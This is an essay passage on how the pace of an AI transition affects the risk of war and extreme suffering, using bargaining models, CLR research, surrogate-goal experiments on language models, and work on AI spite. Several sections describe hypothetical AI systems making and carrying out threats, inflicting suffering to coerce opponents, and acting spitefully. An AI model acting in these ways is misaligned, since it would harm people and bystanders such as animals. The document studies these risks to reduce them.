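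Current evidence suggests that developers may not be open about rapid AI progress. The acceleration at Anthropic is clearest in models that the company has not released, and it withheld evidence because the evidence could help competitors. Secrets about how to speed up AI progress become more valuable in a race. The collection's editors also say that competitive pressure may make the openness that Kreps wants less likely.

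Some information still reaches outsiders. In a document for investors, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The document did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. A rival government could learn from it that Anthropic expected faster progress, but not how much time remained.

Greater speed could still help if AGI arrived soon enough to end an especially dangerous period. But *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a 2024 essay on how rapid automation of research could affect the risk of war, expects faster technological change to increase both the amount and the value of private information. AI-assisted inspection and espionage could help rivals learn about each other, while AI-assisted security could help them keep secrets. The essay expects the dangers to arrive before such tools are good and trusted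 enough to deal with them.

### The same shift over one year or eight

In theory, a fast transition is more likely than a slow one to make commitment problems worse. One reason, as *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out, is that a state that moves far enough ahead may no longer fear punishment for breaking its promises.

Suppose again that B's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, that war costs each side 0.1 of the prize a year, and that a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today. The rising state, A, keeps all the benefit of avoiding war after each shift. The table shows the same total fall spread evenly over different numbers of years. In the last column, B needs a year to notice the change and prepare an attack, so it cannot act until after the first fall.

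| Length of the shift | Fall each year | B can attack at once | B needs a year to notice and prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.40 | War | No war, because B can no longer gain by fighting |
| Two years | 0.20 | War | War |
| Four years | 0.10 | War | War |
| Eight years | 0.05 | Peace is possible | Peace is possible |

If B can attack at once, A can keep the peace only if the shift takes at least six years. Based on the last column, a medium pace could be the most dangerous. A very fast shift is over before B can respond, and a slow one leaves time for a series of deals. A two-year shift gives B time to attack but leaves too little time for those deals.

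This depends on whether B is surprised. If B expects a one-year shift, it can attack just before the shift begins. In the earlier example of a secret programme, B needed only to think the chance that the programme existed was more than one in six to attack. AI companies' public predictions of rapid progress would therefore make a fast transition less likely to surprise a rival, though leaders might not believe those predictions.

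If surprise prevented war, B would also have to accept whatever A offered, fair or not, because it could no longer resist. If B kept the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Fearon expects, it would lose less and might not face this choice.

Slowing AI down would help only if it kept later steps small. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slow-down, though it says a policy that would achieve one is hard to identify. It is more doubtful about a temporary pause, because progress might be more explosive afterwards or continue in secret. Suppose that rivals pause the eight-year shift for three years but keep improving their chips and collecting ideas. If all the missed progress arrives in the first year after the pause, B's chance falls by 0.20 that year instead of 0.05, which gives B a reason to attack before the pause ends. A pause would be more useful if the two sides spent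 it agreeing on how to manage what came next.

### Does speed produce a single winner?

A faster transition can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose that A stays six months ahead of B. If both double their capability every six months, A is twice as capable as B. If they double it every three months, A is four times as capable, and if they double it every month, A is 64 times as capable. A might then control much more of the outcome.

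These numbers measure AI capability, not the chance of winning a war. The effect also depends on whether B can copy A. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage. If B stole A's latest model every few months, it could keep returning to almost A's level.

AI-assisted research could widen the gap between A and B if A's models sped up A's research more than B's models sped up B's. METR's evidence does not show clearly whether this is happening. Anthropic's recent progress looks faster when compared with the company's own past than when compared with models from all developers. But METR suggests that earlier measurements may have understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks. The companies could also be in the same country, in which case a gap between them would not necessarily shift power between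 states.

A single winner could still share the gains, but a faster transition makes a promise to share harder to rely on. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* therefore recommends working early on agreements to share power as well as economic benefits, since some governments value power for its own sake. In a fast transition, leaders might not have time to find a workable division, or might hold out for terms they considered fair until it was too late to agree.

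The essay also describes disputes whose stakes could be harder to divide. One side might oppose powerful AI in anyone's hands while the other is determined to build it. Or one side might want to be free to create any kind of AI system, while the other refuses to allow systems that could suffer. A slow transition would give negotiators more time to look for exceptions or payments, but it would not remove a true conflict of values.

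### Able to fight before able to settle

The order in which AI systems acquire different abilities could affect disputes between them. Clifton argues that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another, design trustworthy successors or foresee the disputes they will face. During that period they may be little better than people at solving information and commitment problems. He associates this danger with the early part of a slow transition in which several AI systems hold power.

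A faster transition shortens the gap between AI systems that can fight and systems that can settle their disputes, if both sets of abilities depend only on the general level of AI. A gap that would last four years at the present pace of research would last less than five months at ten times that pace.

But people and governments may also need time to test a method of settlement and adopt it, and faster research does not necessarily shorten that time. Suppose testing and adoption take another two years, however fast the research goes.

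| Pace of research | Time to develop a method | Time to test and adopt it | Total gap | Progress in weapons during the gap, in years at the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 6 |
| Four times as fast | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 12 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 2 years | 2.4 years | 24 |

Faster research shortens the gap in calendar time, but in this example it also lets weapons improve much more before a trusted method of settlement is ready. The last column assumes that weapons improve as quickly as the rest of the technology, which may be false for weapons that need new factories. The benefit of speed therefore depends on whether it takes longer to invent a working method or to persuade rivals to trust it.

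Competition could also delay the safer designs. Clifton notes that AI systems might know how to build more transparent successors but avoid doing so because the work would put them at a critical disadvantage. A faster transition would increase that disadvantage. If progress were four times as fast as it is now, a side that stopped for six months to build a transparent system would give up as much progress as now takes two years. Speed may therefore lengthen the gap if the obstacle is competitive pressure, although it shortens the gap if the obstacle is not knowing how to build transparent systems.

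Clifton warns that small improvements in the ability to make commitments could encourage systems to issue more threats, so partial progress may not make conflict less likely. Suppose a system gains 0.2 if its rival yields to a threat but loses 0.3 if it has to carry the threat out. It will make the threat only if the rival is more than 60% likely to yield. If a better ability to commit raises that chance from 50% to 70%, the system starts making the threat and has to carry it out 30% of the time. If its commitments became so credible that the rival always yielded, it would never have to carry out the threat. A slow transition could leave systems for years at the intermediate stage, where they make threats and sometimes have to carry them out.

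This argument is still theoretical. It assumes that AI systems will have enough independence to start a conflict and that useful abilities will arrive in this order. If developers built reliable tools for inspection and commitment first, a slow transition would give people longer to use them before the dangerous systems arrived.

### Yearly danger and total exposure

A fast transition can have a higher risk of war each year than a slow one and still have a lower total risk, because it lasts for fewer years. If a slow transition has a 1% risk a year for 20 years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a fast one has an 8% risk a year for two years, the chance is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. The two-year transition has the lower total risk as long as its yearly risk is below about 9.6%.

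These percentages are illustrative and assume that the yearly risk stays constant. Governments could use a slow transition to make themselves safer. If they halved the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% after ten years, the total risk over 20 years would be about 14%, slightly below the total for the short transition. But if competition steadily worsened relations, the extra years would add to the danger.

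The comparison also depends on the risk of war after a fast transition ends. To cover the same 20 years, the fast case must include the 18 years after the transition. If the yearly risk falls to 0.1% in those years, the total for the fast case is about 17%, still below the slow case. If it falls only to 0.5%, the total is about 23%, which is above the slow case. In this example, the fast transition is safer only if the yearly risk afterwards is below about 0.2%. Kreps's claim that AGI would stabilise relations is therefore as important to her case as her claim about the ambiguity before AGI.

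*AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives a reason to worry even if we don't know whether AI will raise or lower the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose the risk is now 1% and rapid progress is equally likely to multiply it by ten or divide it by ten. The average is then about 5%, five times the present level, because the increase would add nine percentage points while the reduction would remove less than one.

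Fast change could also make leaders less likely to behave as the model assumes. They would have little experience of similar situations and might make serious mistakes under stress. The essay adds that a leader may expect AI to replace the people whose support the government now needs. In a democracy, a transition of a year or two could be over before voters had a chance to remove a reckless government. These problems would raise the yearly danger of a fast transition, though nobody has measured by how much.

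The table compares a transition that takes months with one that takes many years.

| Cause or danger | Effect of a fast transition | Effect of a slow transition | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | More progress can stay hidden during the same delay | Uncertainty lasts for more years | Probably fast, unless rivals can follow progress closely |
| Commitment problem | Power may move too far before a new deal | Rivals can compensate each other in steps | Fast if the rival can foresee it; otherwise a middling pace may be worst |
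| Indivisible stakes | A short lead in time may become decisive | Rivals have longer to catch up and find a way to share | Probably fast, but less so if the laggard can copy the leader |
| AI systems that can fight but not settle | The gap may be shorter, with stronger weapons | The gap may last for years | Unclear |
| Total exposure | Fewer years of possibly higher danger | More years of possibly lower danger | Depends on how much the yearly danger rises and what follows |

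## Does a lower chance of war also mean less suffering?

In the earlier example, a fast transition had about a 15% chance of war and a slow one about 18%. If we compare only these probabilities, we treat every war as equally bad. People who prioritize preventing extreme suffering also need to know how much suffering a war would cause, who would suffer, and whether they would suffer even without a war.

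The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, works on "s-risks", meaning events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". It believes that such suffering could result from malice, accident or conflict, and that conflict is among the most important and neglected of these sources. One reason to focus on conflict, according to a commenter on the group's introduction to its work, is that an AI system in a conflict may make people suffer to put pressure on an opponent who cares about them. The commenter contrasted this with a system that is merely indifferent to people, which might kill them or take their resources but would seldom gain anything by making them suffer.

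Clifton (2020) set out the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on this problem in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton starts from Fearon's explanations of war and asks how bargaining would change if the parties could make more credible commitments, redesign themselves and model one another more closely. According to the center's *Research Overview*, the agenda still influences its priorities.

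### When a rarer war does more harm

Clifton argues that the losses from failed bargaining may increase massively as the parties become more capable. Expected harm is the probability of a conflict multiplied by its severity, so a rare conflict between very powerful systems can do more expected harm than a small conflict that is more likely. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Conflict | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
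|---|---|---|---|
| Limited war between states | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| War between very powerful AI systems | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

If a policy halves the first risk but doubles the second, the chance of at least one war falls from about 20% to about 10%, while total expected harm rises from 10.2 to 20.1.

Deterrence can also make war less likely while increasing expected suffering. In an earlier example, B's cost of war was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, and A's cost was 0.1. If more destructive weapons raise A's cost to 0.2, A demands less and the risk of war falls from 33% to 17%. But if the war would now cause ten times as much suffering, expected suffering is five times as high.

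### Victims outside the bargain

In the bargaining model, the losses from war deter the parties because they bear those losses themselves. If neither side cares about a group, that group's suffering does not widen the bargaining range, however great it is. A settlement that suits both sides can also harm animals or digital minds (software that has experiences, if such software is possible).

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes suffering that agents cause deliberately, suffering that is a side effect of things they do for other reasons, and suffering from natural processes. Commenters on the Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction gave examples of side effects. An AI developer who eats meat might want factory farming to spread to other planets. A civilisation spanning many galaxies might use 0.01% of its resources for simulations of nature or very realistic video games. If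 the creatures in them could suffer, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

Peace could even increase this kind of suffering. Suppose both sides use 1% of their resources in ways that harm such victims, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. Peace would then leave 25% more resources for these harmful uses than war would. This is a poor argument for war, which would cause suffering of its own, but it means the terms of a settlement matter as well as whether the sides reach one.

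Animals can't make offers or threats, so they depend on a negotiator who cares about them. In Tomasik's example of a compromise over AGI, the deal reduced the number of suffering animals by 60% because animal welfarists were one of the two parties. The commenter who gave the example of simulations suggested that even a small group might succeed, because its members would care strongly about preventing suffering while most other people would care only weakly about the activities that cause it. If an activity is worth 1 to the people who enjoy it and stopping it is worth 10 to the objectors, any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both better off, provided the objectors have the resources to make it.

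### Threats against what the other side values

An army usually destroys its enemy's tanks to weaken the enemy, but a threatened act only has to be something the target wants to avoid. If the target cares about the welfare of others, the most effective threat may be to make others suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

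The 2020 agenda includes a simple game in which one party demands something from another.

| What happens | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | 5 | −5 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −2 | −10 |

The last row assumes that the threatener carries out the threat, even though it loses 2 and gains nothing by doing so. In a single encounter, a target who expects the threatener to avoid that loss will refuse, so the threat is pointless. But a threatener may follow through because it wants a reputation for keeping its word, or because it bound itself in advance. Clifton adds that AI systems that learn from people could acquire their habits, and people often reject an unfair split of money even though they lose by doing so.

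Better commitment can make a threat worth making even if it often fails, as in the earlier example of threats between AI systems. If the threatener has committed itself and the target gives in 40% of the time, the threatener gains 0.80 on average but has to carry out the threat 60% of the time, and the target loses 8 on average.

Clifton therefore warns that research on credible commitment could make threats more common or more effective. Openness can also help or harm. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before it is finished. But openness can also make a threat work. In a game of Chicken, where the first driver to swerve loses, throwing away the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver can see it. Human law offers one model for separating useful commitments from dangerous ones, since it enforces contracts but typically doesn't let people ask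 to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat.

### Making a carried-out threat harmless

Surrogate goals may reduce the suffering from threats without reducing the number of threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an AI agent so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values. Suppose a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses.

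In Clifton's version of the game, the threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2 when it carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, so it prefers to target that goal. If the agent gives in 40% of the time, the owner's expected loss falls from 8 to 2 and the threatener's expected gain rises from 0.80 to 0.86, even though the agent refuses just as often as before.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Training the model further on examples or using a three-step procedure worked much better than simply instructing it. The procedure uses one prompt to detect a threat to burn money, a second to rewrite it as the ordinary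 threat, and a third to get a response to the rewritten version. The steps are separate because a model may be less likely to give in if the prompt shows that the threat is harmless.

The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

A surrogate goal also has to be believable, or the rival will keep threatening what the owner really values. The owner may be tempted to add another surrogate goal to protect the first, and could end up conceding more each time. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), adds that a party may demand more if it expects failed bargaining to harm it less, so its rival may refuse to take part unless it can be sure that this won't happen.

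### Spite and unforgivingness

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting, at least in some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This includes vengefulness but not punishment meant only to deter future harm.

Spite makes war seem less harmful to each side, because the rival's losses partly make up for its own. Suppose again that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side now subtracts a fraction of the other's payoff from its own.

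| Fraction subtracted | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| 1 | None |

A narrower bargaining range leaves less room for error about the other side's strength or demands. Clifton makes a similar point about unforgiving agents. In the extreme case, such an agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement, so two of them with different preferences will fight. He considers such extreme agents unlikely, but milder versions also make conflict more likely.

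A spiteful system might cause suffering after winning a war, or without one. *A case for model persona research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) argues that powerful AI systems with sadistic or spiteful traits could produce outcomes significantly worse than the destruction of everything valuable.

Training could produce spite by rewarding relative performance. Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. Rewarding each agent for its own score teaches it not to do this, but keeping only the higher scorer teaches it to do so, because it ends with 9 points and the other with 7. An agent might also learn spite from people who retaliate when it does them no good, or because a reputation for spite makes others yield. Training may also fail to discourage excessive punishment. If the threat of punishment deters every agent, no agent carries it out,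 so the harm to the punisher never affects training.

A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* noted that spite evolved in people through competition, and that the training of language models had not at the time included competition between agents. Some training since then has. A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, listed in gwern.net's *‘MARL’ directory*, is about improving language models' reasoning by having them play zero-sum games against themselves. This shows that the conditions for spite can arise in training, but not that the models became spiteful.

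Developers could try to make AI systems less spiteful by rewarding absolute scores, giving agents some credit for helping others, or removing examples of pointless retaliation from the training data. Rivals might find a system easier to exploit if they knew it was less spiteful, and the system may sometimes need to punish bad behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk still considers efforts to reduce spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

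### How strong is the case?

The most obvious objection is that all of this is speculative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* acknowledges that no specific path to catastrophe seems particularly likely. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes testing AI systems for spite, excessive punishment and a tendency to make large threats, but Taylor is fairly uncertain whether results from current models will apply to much more capable ones.

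Expected-harm calculations also depend on probabilities that nobody knows. If the chance of war between powerful AI systems in the first table were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, its expected harm would be 0.1, less than that of the limited war. No available evidence can distinguish between those two probabilities. This uncertainty is a reason to consider severity when choosing policies, but it also makes it hard to justify accepting a clearly higher risk of ordinary war to reduce a remote risk of a worse one. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing ways to judge whether its own proposals would reduce extreme suffering or make it worse.

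Another objection is that capable parties have strong reasons to compromise, especially when conflict would be disastrous for them. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI systems will probably adopt safer bargaining methods by default, but thinks the stakes justify work to make this more likely. The objection is persuasive when the parties would bear the losses themselves, but much less so when the victims are outside the bargain or when an agent values harming others.

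### What severity adds to the choice of pace

The fast transition has a lower chance of war, but that doesn't make it the better choice if a war during it would cause over about 20% more suffering than one during the slow transition. Later wars might also be worse than early ones because the parties would be more powerful, so it matters when in a transition war is most likely.

Clifton notes that rapid jumps in capability may make a single dominant actor more likely. Conflict would be less likely once that actor was in control, but how animals and digital minds were treated would then depend on its values. If it were spiteful or indifferent to them, no one else would have the power to bargain for them.

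A slower transition would give developers more time to adopt safeguards before AI systems make binding commitments. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI system adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, and that even sensible rules could accidentally prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for this case would have little downside, but someone has to think of it in time. The extra time would help less if developers used it to train AI systems to outscore one another.
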